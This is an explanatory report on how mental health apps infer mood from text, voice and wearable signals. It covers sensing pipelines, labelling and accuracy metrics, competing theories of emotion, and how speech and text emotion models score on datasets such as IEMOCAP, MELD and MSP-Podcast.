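# Inferring mood from text, voice and wearable signals in mental health apps

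## What the apps try to infer and how accuracy is measured

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that builds systems to recognise and respond to human emotions. Schlicher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally adaptive support*, trace the term to Rosalind Picard in 1997. They say the field worked mostly with healthy volunteers in controlled settings until phones and wearable sensors began supplying everyday data in the 2010s. Mental health apps now use its methods to estimate how a person feels from what they write, how they sound or what a wrist sensor picks up. An app may then show a score, change the tone of a chatbot's reply, suggest a breathing exercise or alert someone.

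A user might type "I'm fine" to a wellbeing chatbot, then say it aloud in a flat voice while their watch shows a pulse of 96, up from a usual 70. The words are the only signal the user chose to send. They may be true, or just polite, or a way to end the conversation, and a language model can infer almost nothing from two words without earlier messages to compare. The flat voice could come from sadness, but also from a cold, a bad night's sleep or a colleague at the next desk, and some people always talk that way. The pulse shows that the body is working harder than usual, but not whether the cause is pleasant. Google, which sells watches that look for this sort of change, says that standing up quickly, brief walks, eating, caffeine and the onset of illness can all trigger its alert.

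An app could add all this up and conclude that the user is hiding distress. A tired person who has just climbed the stairs, and who is fine, would produce the same readings. (Psychologists also dispute whether emotions have fixed outward signs at all, which would matter even with perfect sensors.)

Several types of product were in use in 2026. General chatbots work from text. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an option for adults to name someone the company may alert about a serious self-harm concern. Voice tools score speech. Canary Speech (2026) put one on Zoom's app marketplace for telehealth visits, and Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* describes another for software developers. Watches from Google and Garmin report on stress, and Google's readings appear in its Google Health app, which was called Fitbit until May 2026. Other apps ask people how they feel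 and keep a log. Researchers are also testing combinations of these signals. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes a University of Ottawa prototype that uses heart rate variability, speech tone and text, supported by a 24-person study.

### Emotion, mood, stress and disorder

These apps use several words for feelings interchangeably, although the words refer to states of very different lengths. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, defines an emotion as an episode in which most of the body's systems change together because the person has judged some event relevant to their major concerns. The changes include bodily arousal, expression, the urge to act and the feeling itself. Scherer argues that emotions must be short because such a large response uses up resources. A workable range is seconds to minutes. People tend to remember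 emotions as lasting longer, and *What is an Emotion?*, a university textbook chapter, calls the belief that they last for hours or days a common misperception.

A mood is weaker and more diffuse than an emotion, often has no apparent cause, and can last for hours or days. Scherer's examples include gloomy, listless and buoyant moods.

A disorder is a condition that a clinician diagnoses and that lasts for weeks or more. Scherer notes that being in a depressed mood is quite normal, while always being depressed may be a sign of a clinical syndrome that needs medical attention. A diagnosis of depression also depends on factors such as sleep, appetite, concentration and how well the person is coping with daily life, so even a perfect record of someone's sadness would not be enough to diagnose it.

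Stress is hard to fit into this scheme because the word has two meanings. It can mean the body's response to a demand, such as a faster pulse and sweatier skin. Google notes that this response may also follow welcome events, such as a promotion or a new baby. Stress can also mean perceived stress, the feeling of having more to deal with than one can manage. Someone on a treadmill has a strong bodily response but perhaps no perceived stress, while someone lying on the sofa worrying about debt may feel very stressed with little bodily response.

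Companies often mix these meanings in their product descriptions. Google states on its support page that its "Body Response" feature detects sudden, rapid rises in activity of the autonomic nervous system (which controls pulse and sweating) and does not track overall perceived stress. On the same page, it describes an optional notification for when the watch senses "signs of stress or worry". But worry is about something, and a skin sensor can't detect what. The notification then invites the wearer to log a mood, so a few minutes of nervous-system activity can lead to an entry in a mood diary. On its store page, Google says only that the alert comes when the watch detects "signs of stress".

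Garmin defines what it measures even more loosely. Its *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* describes a 0-to-100 score for "overall stress", which the watch derives from heart rate variability while the wearer is inactive. The company says training, sleep and nutrition all affect it. Canary Speech's phrase "vocal biomarker" tends to suggest a disorder, since doctors use "biomarker" for a measurable sign of a biological process or disease.

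Apple distinguishes emotion from mood in its guide to the Apple Watch Ultra, where the wearer logs either a momentary emotion ("right now") or a daily mood ("overall today"). This distinction is much easier to keep when wearers report their own state than when an app infers it.

### Categories and scales

Whatever the time span, a model can sort feelings into categories or rate them on scales. Paul Ekman's "big six" categories are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and Robert Plutchik's model adds trust and anticipation. Among the scales, valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Some researchers add dominance, roughly how much in control the person feels. *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health*, a 2025 review by Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues, places anger and surprise high on arousal, and sadness and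 contentment low.

Scales make it easier to see how the signals in the opening case conflict. The words suggest pleasant valence, while the voice suggests low arousal and the pulse suggests high arousal. A category model would have to give this mix a single label. Scales also have a weakness, because two people who rate their arousal as 7 out of 10 may not mean the same thing.

Reviewers disagree about which approach is more common. Jordan and colleagues find that most work on speech uses the Ekman and Plutchik categories, largely because annotators can apply them easily. They consider the scales comparatively underexplored, but Schlicher and colleagues describe the scales as widely used for both speech and text.

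### From sensor to screen

Nearly all the systems follow the same steps, whatever signal they use. They capture data, divide it into time windows, compute features, make predictions, smooth them, and display a result or act on it. "Real time" can refer to any of these steps, and the delays range from milliseconds to days.

Wearables collect data quickly, and they are getting faster. A watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and detecting how much comes back, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). Some watches also measure electrodermal activity (EDA), which is how sweating changes the skin's electrical conductance. Kollat (2026), in *Apple Watch Series 12 checks your heart rate 60 times more often*, reports that Apple's September 2026 watch takes a reading every five seconds, which implies one every five minutes before. An app gets voice data only while the person is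 talking, and text only when they press send. A user who withdraws for three days supplies neither, though the withdrawal might be the most important thing to notice.

A single reading carries little information, so the software groups readings into windows and gives one answer for each. *From Stress to Affect* (2026), a study of wrist and chest sensors, used windows of 2.5 seconds, or ten samples at four per second. *Synheart Emotion* (2025), whose model runs on the user's own device, used windows of 120 seconds, with a new one starting every 60. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers wanted to measure. Heart rate variability is the small variation in the time between beats, and 2.5 seconds is too short to measure it because it holds only about three beats. Two minutes contain enough beats, but the answer then lags. If panic starts ten seconds before a window closes, the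 other 110 seconds of calm will mostly outweigh it.

Some studies use far longer windows. *EmoPhone* (2026) took phone and wearable data from two windows just before each questionnaire and from six three-hour blocks of the day. *AdaptStress* (2026) used three to nine days of Garmin data to forecast stress levels one to seven days ahead. Over several days, the target is much closer to mood than to emotion, whatever the output is called.

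The software next computes features, the numbers that summarise each window. For the pulse, these include SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals between beats, and RMSSD, which measures how much each interval differs from the next. For voice, Jordan and colleagues distinguish acoustic features, which software can compute over milliseconds, from prosodic ones such as pitch contour, speech rate and pauses, which take longer to show. Flatness is prosodic, so it is hard to judge from the two syllables of "I'm fine", and the software would also need to know how the person usually sounds. For text, a language model turns the message into a long list of numbers that reflects the words in their context. Many newer systems use a neural network that learns its own features instead of relying on hand-picked ones.

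The prediction usually takes a fraction of a second, which is probably what most vendors mean when they advertise real-time analysis. The output may be a category with a probability, or a position on the valence and arousal scales. For each window of speech in a recording or live call, Hume AI's software returns scores from a list of 413 names for expressions and 190 for voice qualities, such as "monotone".

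Raw predictions vary from one window to the next, so designers average several of them or have the app wait until a few in a row agree. This reduces false alarms but adds delay. Other delays come from how a product schedules its alerts. Google states that its watches identify the physical signals in real time but alert the wearer roughly 10 minutes later, with a prompt to reflect on their current state. The wearer then logs their mood as it is about 10 minutes after the event, and the app plots the mood and the event on the same timeline.

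The systems differ most in what they do with the result. Garmin shows a number. *Real-Time Stress Monitoring, Detection, and Management in College Students* (2025) describes a research app, mHELP, that can prompt the user to do a breathing or focus exercise when the watch detects high stress. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), experts tried EmBot, a prototype whose chatbot starts a conversation after a wearable detects stress. Several wanted the chatbot to give its reason, such as a raised heart rate, and some wanted users to be able to ask for it. That seems sensible, since only the user knows whether something else, such as climbing stairs, was the cause. OpenAI's alerts are slower by design because, Android Authority reports, after the automated system detects possible talk of self-harm, trained human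 reviewers read the conversation and decide whether to notify the contact.

### What counts as the right answer

To score a model, researchers need a reference label for each window of data, meaning the answer they treat as correct. The label can come from the stimulus, an observer, the person being assessed or a clinician.

Laboratory studies often base the label on the stimulus they gave the participant. WESAD, a public dataset that *From Stress to Affect* used, includes recordings of volunteers at rest, watching amusing clips, and giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Every window from the speech is labeled "stress". This method gives clean timing and takes little effort, but it ignores how the participant reacted. Somebody who enjoys public speaking still gets the label "stress", so a model that correctly detected the enjoyment would be marked wrong.

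Observer labels come from people who listen to a clip or read a message and judge the feeling in it. They capture how someone comes across but miss whatever the person hid or never expressed. A model trained on these labels learns to imitate the observers' judgments. Hume AI's *About the Science*, which covers an older set of models, describes the company's labels as proxies for how people tend to label expressions and warns against treating them as direct inferences of emotional experience.

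Self-report labels are usually collected in everyday life through ecological momentary assessment (EMA), also called experience sampling, in which a phone asks a few short questions several times a day, such as how stressed the person feels right now. Asking in the moment avoids most memory distortion. EMA still misses the feelings of people who cannot name them or would rather not disclose them. People are also likely to ignore prompts when they are busy or upset, so answers are probably missing from their worst moments. In the opening case, using self-report as the reference would be circular, because "I'm fine" is itself a self-report. The app would be scored as right for believing the user and wrong for suspecting distress, even if the suspicion was correct.

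Clinical labels come from an interview with a trained assessor. They are the closest thing to a standard for identifying a disorder, though clinicians do not always agree. Each label covers weeks, so it cannot show whether the person felt low on a particular afternoon.

Because interviews are expensive, many studies use the PHQ-9 instead. This questionnaire asks how often the person has had each of nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27, and researchers commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of probable depression. The score still relies on self-report. Apple's Health app offers the PHQ-9 alongside the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale, and *Understand and use Mental Health Assessments in the Health app* explains that users get a risk level and that only a clinician can diagnose. Schlicher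 and colleagues add that the PHQ-9 measures persistent symptoms while emotion models capture momentary changes. Success at predicting one is therefore weak evidence of success at predicting the other.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people use an app that screens for depression, and 50 of them have depression. The app flags 40 of those 50, and also 190 of the 950 who do not. The table gives the usual measures for this app, for the same app in a clinic where half the users have depression, and for an app that never flags anyone.

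| Measure | How to calculate it | App, 5% have depression | Same app, 50% have depression | Flags nobody, 5% have depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all answers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Flagged cases ÷ all cases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Specificity | Unflagged non-cases ÷ all non-cases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Flagged cases ÷ everyone flagged | 0.17 | 0.80 | undefined |
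| Macro F1 | Average of the F1 scores of both classes | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Cohen's kappa | (Observed − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0 |

The useless app has the highest plain accuracy. For a user who has just had an alert, the most important row is precision, the share of flags that are correct, which medical papers call positive predictive value. With the same sensitivity and specificity, four in five flags are correct in the clinic but only about one in six among the general users, because the general users include many more healthy people who can be flagged by mistake. A company's precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also reports how common the condition was in its test.

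F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. The screening app agrees with the truth 80% of the time, but an app that flagged 23% of users at random would agree 74.3% of the time. Kappa is the real app's improvement over that chance level, as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more raters, and researchers use it mostly to check observer labels before training a model on them. If raters barely agree on which clips sound sad, a high score against their majority vote is weak evidence that a model can detect sadness.

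Valence and arousal are continuous, so hits and misses do not apply. The common measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). If x is the model's score and y the reference,

CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) ÷ [variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

A concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Ordinary correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, while the CCC also penalises scores that are too high, too low or vary too little. If a model follows every rise and fall in a person's arousal exactly but always reads one standard deviation too high, its correlation is 1 but its CCC is 2 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. The CCC is the fairer measure for an app that acts when arousal crosses a threshold.

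### Testing on people the model has not met

Emotion datasets are rarely balanced. *Synheart Emotion* used 488 windows, of which 53.5% were baseline, 29.7% stress and 16.8% amusement. A model that labelled every window "baseline" would have an accuracy of 53.5% but a macro F1 of only 0.23, so a paper that reports only accuracy deserves some suspicion. The 488 windows came from just 12 people, so they provide much less independent evidence than 488 unrelated samples would.

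Measured accuracy also depends on how the data is split. If researchers shuffle all the windows and set some aside for testing, the same people appear in both the training and test sets. Resting pulse, skin and voice differ a great deal from person to person, so the model can score well partly by recognising individuals. Overlapping windows make this worse. For EmoWear, the other dataset in *From Stress to Affect*, each window shared eight of its ten samples with the next, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training data into the test set. The study avoided this with leave-one-subject-out testing, in which a model is trained on everyone but one person and tested on that person, and the process is repeated for each person.

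This is the right test for an app that has to work on the day someone installs it. An app that learns its user's habits over several weeks should instead be tested by training the model on a person's earlier data and having it predict their later data.

Even a held-out participant sat in the same laboratory as the others, wore the same device and did the same tasks. In external validation, researchers test the finished model, unchanged, on people and recordings from a different source, such as another clinic, another make of watch or another language. The proportion of people with the condition usually changes too, so precision has to be recalculated for each new group, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

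## Theories of emotion and whether feelings have readable signs

External validation can show that a model fails on new people, but not why. The model may be poor, or the emotion may have no outward sign that is consistent across people. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether emotions have such signs, and their three main theories differ on what a microphone or wrist sensor could detect.

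### What the theories predict

Basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman did much to develop, holds that certain emotions evolved as responses to recurring situations, each with its own typical expression and pattern of bodily change. Anger, for example, should bring furrowed brows, wide eyes, tightened lips and different nervous-system activity from fear. Hardly anyone thinks the pattern is identical every time. Ekman and others accept that people suppress what they feel or follow "display rules" about what to show in company. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, compare the pattern to a fingerprint, which varies with pressure and sweat but still identifies its owner. If the theory is right, an app with good enough sensors and a good enough model could identify the emotion.

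Appraisal theory starts from how a person evaluates an event. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) lists the main evaluations as novelty, pleasantness, relevance to the person's goals and personal significance. According to *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019), individual evaluations directly produce individual elements of an expression. For example, a sudden event might raise the brows, and an obstacle might draw them together. Observers infer the evaluations from the expression, then settle on a word such as "angry". On this theory, the signs carry information about the person's judgement of the event. Two students who failed the same exam may look and sound quite different if one had already decided to leave the course.

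The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion predicts no fixed pattern for any emotion. In her account, the brain uses past experience to make sense of sensations from the body and the world, and "anger" is a word for many different episodes that people group together for some purpose. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and each of these needs different support from the heart and lungs. Barrett adds in *Variation is the norm* that bodily responses depend on context, so they are not random. Siegel and colleagues, who include Barrett, reject the common reading of her theory as one of valence and arousal, because those two scales leave out much of what separates one emotion from another.

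Robert Levenson, a long-time collaborator of Ekman's who defends basic emotions, attributes the variation to laboratory stimuli such as still pictures, which he argues are too weak to produce the full pattern that should appear in real life. Siegel and colleagues object that if researchers blame every irregular result on weak stimuli or interference, almost no evidence could count against the theory. That seems fair, but their own position has a similar problem. It predicts variation, which bad measurement also produces, and it allows each emotion a distinct average pattern as long as individual cases vary widely around it. Researchers could settle this by deliberately varying the situation and checking whether the body's response changes with it, but few studies have done so.

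### Faces, and what carries over to voices

The best-known test of these ideas concerns the face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) asked whether each of Ekman's "big six" emotions has a facial expression that appears reliably when the emotion occurs, rarely appears otherwise, and holds across situations and cultures. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

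People usually don't make the facial expression predicted for the emotion they feel. A meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that the predicted face appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% across the emotions. This is in effect a sensitivity of 0.22. Specificity is mostly unknown because few studies report how often the same face appeared without the emotion, so nobody can calculate how often a scowl means anger. Even the supposedly genuine smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is a doubtful sign of happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

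Barrett and colleagues conclude that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough to justify inferring how someone feels from their face. They argue that the meaning of an expression depends heavily on context. *Context Reconsidered* illustrates this with a cropped photograph of a woman's face. The expression looks different in the full picture, which shows the tennis player Serena Williams in triumph after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

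Critics replied that six prototypical faces are too narrow a test. They argue that people express dozens of emotions through face, body and voice together, and that both the six categories and the valence and arousal scales capture only a fraction of this. According to Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend a revised basic emotion theory, have dropped the assumption that an expression must be momentary and facial. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) provides some large-scale evidence for the critics. It used 45,231 videos of people reacting, from North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished emotional experiences. But a difference found across thousands of videos may still be a poor guide to what one person feels on a given evening. *Professional actors demonstrate variability,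 not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) tested 13 emotion categories using photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific faces, even though actors are presumably trying to be understood.

The review did not set out to cover voices, so these percentages don't apply to them, but its criticisms of method do. Posed faces match the textbook expressions much better than spontaneous faces do, and speech datasets recorded by actors probably have the same flaw. Observers also appear to agree much more when they pick from a short list of emotion words than when they describe a face freely, and people who label speech often work from such lists. Keltner and Cordaro themselves write that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between an emotion and a set of facial actions or vocal cues.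 The disagreement about voices is therefore over how strong and how general the link is, which can't be settled by studying faces.

### Whether emotions have separate bodily patterns

The two main reviews reached opposite conclusions about pulse and sweat. Sylvia Kreibig's 2010 review, which covered 134 studies and 16 emotions, summarised the most common response for each emotion and found strong evidence of distinct patterns. Siegel and colleagues point out that, unlike a meta-analysis, it gave small and large studies equal weight and did not estimate how big the changes were.

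Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled about 200 laboratory studies published between 1950 and 2013, with 8,443 adults from non-clinical samples. In each study, researchers recorded a baseline, induced an emotion with something like a film or an imagined scene, and measured the change. Siegel and colleagues converted the changes to standard deviations to compare them.

Many measures changed, but in much the same way for different emotions. The number of brief rises in skin conductance went up by 0.45 to 0.61 standard deviations in anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Heart rate rose by 0.52 standard deviations in anger and 0.49 in fear. No change was unique to one emotion, and studies of the same emotion often disagreed. Differences in participants, procedure and recording quality each accounted for no more than 5% of the variation between studies of any emotion.

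A pattern across several measures might still separate emotions that no single measure can, so the team also trained a classifier on the combined measures. It sorted 241 cases into the five emotions and a neutral condition, and got 31.5% right. Random guessing would get about one in six right, but always answering "anger" would get 31.1%, because 75 of the cases were anger. The classifier's advantage is clearer on macro F1, which gives each category equal weight. Its published results work out at 0.24, against 0.08 for always answering "anger". It recognised 46 of the 75 anger cases but only 4 of the 37 fear cases.

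This is weaker evidence against separate patterns than it first appears. Each case was a study average, not a person, and the team had to estimate more than half of the values because most studies recorded only a few measures. Barrett was a senior author of this paper and the lead author of the face review, so the two are not independent. Kreibig has suggested that some emotions have subtypes, such as an activated sadness that raises heart rate and a deactivated one that lowers it. Averaging the two would hide both patterns. But subtypes would also give an app more patterns to tell apart and more chances to confuse them.

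Individual experiments often do better at telling emotions apart. In 2010 and 2013, two research groups each trained classifiers that could distinguish emotions using bodily signals. Both groups used the same music and films but found different patterns. Siegel and colleagues explain this by comparison with the average American family, which had 3.13 people in 2014 even though no actual family has that number. A classifier can likewise sort a dataset using an average that describes nobody in it. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) raises the related problem that researchers start with the categories, choose stimuli that separate them well, and then train a model to find them. When Siegel's team instead let software group the data without labels, the groups barely matched the emotion names (an overlap of about 0.07 on a scale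 from 0 to 1).

Later work has not settled the question. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) looked for recurring bodily states in healthy older adults as they watched short film clips. The states clustered more in some emotional clips than in others, which gives some support to the view that emotions have bodily patterns. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or another order effect may have contributed.

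### Why fear, excitement and exercise look alike

The autonomic nervous system has two main branches. The sympathetic branch releases energy for effort, and the parasympathetic branch conserves and restores it. *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, from the notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, states that the system evolved for moving the body, not for having emotions.

When someone hears a loud bang, the brain prepares the body for action before it has determined what action is needed. Sympathetic nerves signal the sweat glands, salty fluid fills the ducts, and the skin conducts electricity better. The parasympathetic branch has little influence on these glands, so skin conductance mostly follows sympathetic activity, rising with effort or alertness and falling with calm. Heat also raises it.

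Both branches of the autonomic nervous system control heart rate. At rest, the parasympathetic vagus nerve keeps the heart below its natural pace. When the muscles need more oxygen, or the brain expects that they soon will, the vagus nerve slows the heart less and sympathetic nerves speed it up further. Running for a bus creates this need directly, while fear prepares a person to run and excitement prepares them to jump up and cheer. In each case the heart has to pump more blood, and it needs no separate signal for whether the event is welcome. A motion sensor can help to rule out exercise as the cause of a faster heart rate, but it can't distinguish a frightening phone call from a thrilling one.

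The usual summary, that sweat and pulse measure arousal, is slightly too simple. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, links skin conductance to arousal but lists heart rate among the measures specific to valence. One reason is that the heart often slows for a few seconds when people look at an unpleasant picture. But heart rate doesn't separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones either. In the pooled results from Siegel and colleagues, it rose by 0.33 standard deviations in happiness, less than in anger or fear, but hardly changed in disgust (0.07), which is also unpleasant. Bodily arousal is also related to feeling worked up but isn't the same thing. Brief rises in skin conductance, for example, increased in sadness about as much as in anger, although sadness usually ranks low on the arousal scale.

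Some engineers are more confident that feelings have readable signs. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which compares models on 19 wearable datasets, calls wearable signals a "direct, involuntary window into emotional states". The signals are largely involuntary, which is an advantage over words, but the claim that they are direct is harder to defend.

### What an app could claim

If basic emotion theory is right, an app may name an emotion category, such as "anxious", with a probability, but only after it has shown good sensitivity and precision for that emotion in people who were not acting. The face review and the pooled bodily data give little reason to expect a single signal to achieve this.

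Appraisal theory supports a more modest claim, either about valence and arousal or about the user's evaluation of an event, such as that it seems to matter to them and is going badly. An app needs to know something about the event to make such a claim, so words are more useful than a pulse. El-Tawil and colleagues found some support for this when they tested models trained on observers' labels. The models predicted speakers' own valence ratings only moderately (a concordance correlation of about 0.3), but reached 0.6 to 0.8 when the content was highly significant to the speaker. However, the language model used to estimate significance also gave some of the best predictions, so the result needs repeating with human ratings of significance.

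Under constructed emotion theory, an app can infer the least about a new user's emotions. It could tell the user in the opening example that their pulse is well above its usual rate and ask what is going on. Google's support page roughly stays within this limit by describing sudden rises in nervous-system activity, but its store page goes further by referring to "signs of stress". The theory allows somewhat more over time, since Siegel and colleagues think machine learning might find patterns within one person by combining bodily data with repeated self-reports. After some months, an app might be able to tell the user that they have usually reported feeling anxious on evenings with a similar pulse. The label "anxious" would come from the user's own reports, and the app would still have to ask whether it fits tonight.

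## How text and voice models perform on labelled datasets

Most text and voice models learn from observer labels, which come from people who have never met the speaker. Developers then test a model by counting how often it matches new labels of the same kind.

### From word lists to language models

The simplest text method is a lexicon, a list of words with emotion ratings collected from people. The NRC VAD Lexicon rates each word for valence, arousal and dominance. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) scores a sentence by averaging the ratings of its words on a scale from −1 to 1. Anyone can check the result by hand, but averaging ignores how words combine, so "happy" still raises the score of "not happy". Some short remarks, such as "Okay" and "What?", contain no rated words, so Jing and Laban had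 to leave out a fifth of the lines in one conversational dataset.

A text encoder such as RoBERTa deals with the first problem. It is a neural network trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text, and it turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Researchers add a small final layer that converts these numbers into emotion scores, then fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled examples. One source of examples is GoEmotions, a collection of English Reddit comments. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), three to five people labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if no two of them agreed on any emotion.

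Prompted language models need no labelled examples. The developer supplies the text and a list of emotions, and the model picks one. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *From Generative to Discriminative*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B the correct transcripts of lines from the sitcom *Friends*. It scored a macro F1 of 0.47 over seven emotions, higher than any of the models they ran on the audio alone. Longer texts give a model more information. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on people's accounts of recent emotional events, which averaged about 95 words. The stronger models matched or beat human observers on some tasks, though all of them had trouble identifying positive emotions.

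### From pitch to audio language models

Speech emotion recognition began in the 1990s with measurements that researchers chose by hand. Pitch and energy (roughly, loudness) are the most familiar. Spectral features describe how the sound's energy is distributed between low and high frequencies. Anger and joy, for example, can put more energy into the middle and high range, according to Jordan and colleagues. Formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, shift when the tract changes shape, as when someone smiles. The free program openSMILE computes standard sets of these features, which makes studies easier to compare. A conventional classifier then learns which combinations of features go with each label.

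Newer systems learn their own features. The self-supervised speech encoders WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden sections, and researchers then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of labelled clips. The encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, is also a good starting point. All of these encoders pick up what a person said as well as how they said it, so a "speech-only" model's score does not measure tone of voice alone.

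An audio language model joins a speech encoder to a language model. In the small version that Watawana and colleagues built, Whisper's encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a two-layer network called a projector converts them into the form that the language model, Llama 3.2 3B, uses for words. The prompt contains the converted vectors, instructions and a list of emotions, and the model generates a label. Watawana and colleagues also tried predicting the label with a simple classification layer instead of generating it as a word, which improved macro F1 in 10 of 14 set-ups.

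The "I'm fine" in the opening example is spoken flatly and lasts about a second. A text encoder needs a transcript of it, which Whisper or a similar program has to supply. The large version of RoBERTa splits the transcript into a few pieces and represents each piece as 1,024 numbers. The final layer turns these into a probability for each emotion, perhaps 0.6 for neutral and 0.3 for happy (invented figures). The flat delivery can't affect these probabilities because it isn't in the transcript.

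A speech encoder takes in the sound wave, usually as 16,000 measurements per second. WavLM converts each second into about 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one vector for every 20 milliseconds. The software averages the vectors, and a final layer might give 0.5 for neutral and 0.35 for sad. Both the speaker's flat pitch and a cheap microphone can affect these scores.

Many systems combine text and voice. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSER, an architecture that combines text and speech information at several layers of the network. Combining the two only at the end lowered macro F1 by about 6% on average.

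### The recordings and the people who labelled them

IEMOCAP, from 2008, is one of the most widely used speech collections. It contains about 12 hours of scripted and improvised dialogues, performed in pairs by ten actors. *MSF-SER* (2025) counts 10,039 utterances, and *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) reports that six people labelled them. Many studies use only four labels (angry, happy, sad and neutral), merging "excited" into "happy" and dropping the other categories. IEMOCAP has no official training and test split, so researchers make their own. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites a survey which found that about 81% of papers using IEMOCAP had results nobody could reproduce, mainly for this reason.

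MELD consists of 13,708 utterances from *Friends*, with seven emotion labels, including neutral. The lines are scripted but conversational, and much of the emotion depends on delivery and on what came before. The labellers could see the dialogue, but a model usually gets one line at a time.

CMU-MOSEI contains more than 23,000 segments of spontaneous speech from online videos in which people give opinions, with ratings for the strength of each of Ekman's six emotions. Many speakers state their feelings outright ("I loved it"). Studies often keep only the strongest emotion in each clip. This loses some information, because Jing and Laban found that emotions tied for strongest in 12.7% of the clips they used.

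MSP-Podcast is the largest of the four and the hardest. It consists of short clips of natural speech from published podcasts, and *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) reports that release 2.0 has 267,905 utterances from 3,641 speakers. At least five people label each clip through a crowdsourcing site. They choose a main emotion, may add secondary ones, and rate valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7. The final category is the majority vote and the ratings are averaged, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) explains.

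These labellers often disagree. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 for IEMOCAP but only 0.23 for an earlier release of MSP-Podcast, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Labellers reached no agreed label for 25% of clips in IEMOCAP and 19.4% in MSP-Podcast. IEMOCAP uses actors, who presumably exaggerate a little, which would explain why listeners agree more about them. Agreement was also low when labellers rated clips on scales. In MSP-Podcast, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.33 for valence and 0.27 for arousal.

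Disagreement also depends on the recordings and the raters. In *Emotional Voice Messages (EMOVOME) database* (2024), five people rated spontaneous voice messages. Pairs of raters agreed well on valence (Cohen's kappa 0.61 to 0.75) but much less on arousal (0.08 to 0.41). This is surprising, because arousal is supposed to be easy to hear in a voice. Perhaps raters can use the words of a message to judge valence but have no shared standard for how worked up somebody sounds.

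### Scores on acted and spontaneous speech

A model's accuracy can vary widely depending on the recordings. Jing and Laban tested OpenAI's GPT-audio 1.5 on eNTERFACE'05, a set of 1,287 acted clips in which each sentence expresses a chosen emotion ("Aaaaah a cockroach!!!"). With both audio and transcript, its best accuracy was 91% over six emotions. On MELD, which has seven labels, its accuracy was 54% to 58%. Much of the eNTERFACE'05 accuracy comes from the script, since GPT-audio was right on up to 85% of those clips from the transcript alone.

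On the four-emotion version of IEMOCAP, Watawana and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, which they did not train themselves, scored a macro F1 of 0.77 from speech alone. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.54 from correct transcripts. On MELD, Gemma did better, scoring 0.47 against 0.43 for the best speech-only model, Qwen3-Omni-30B. So the voice matters a good deal in IEMOCAP, while the words matter more in MELD, although these are different models and some may have been trained on these old public recordings.

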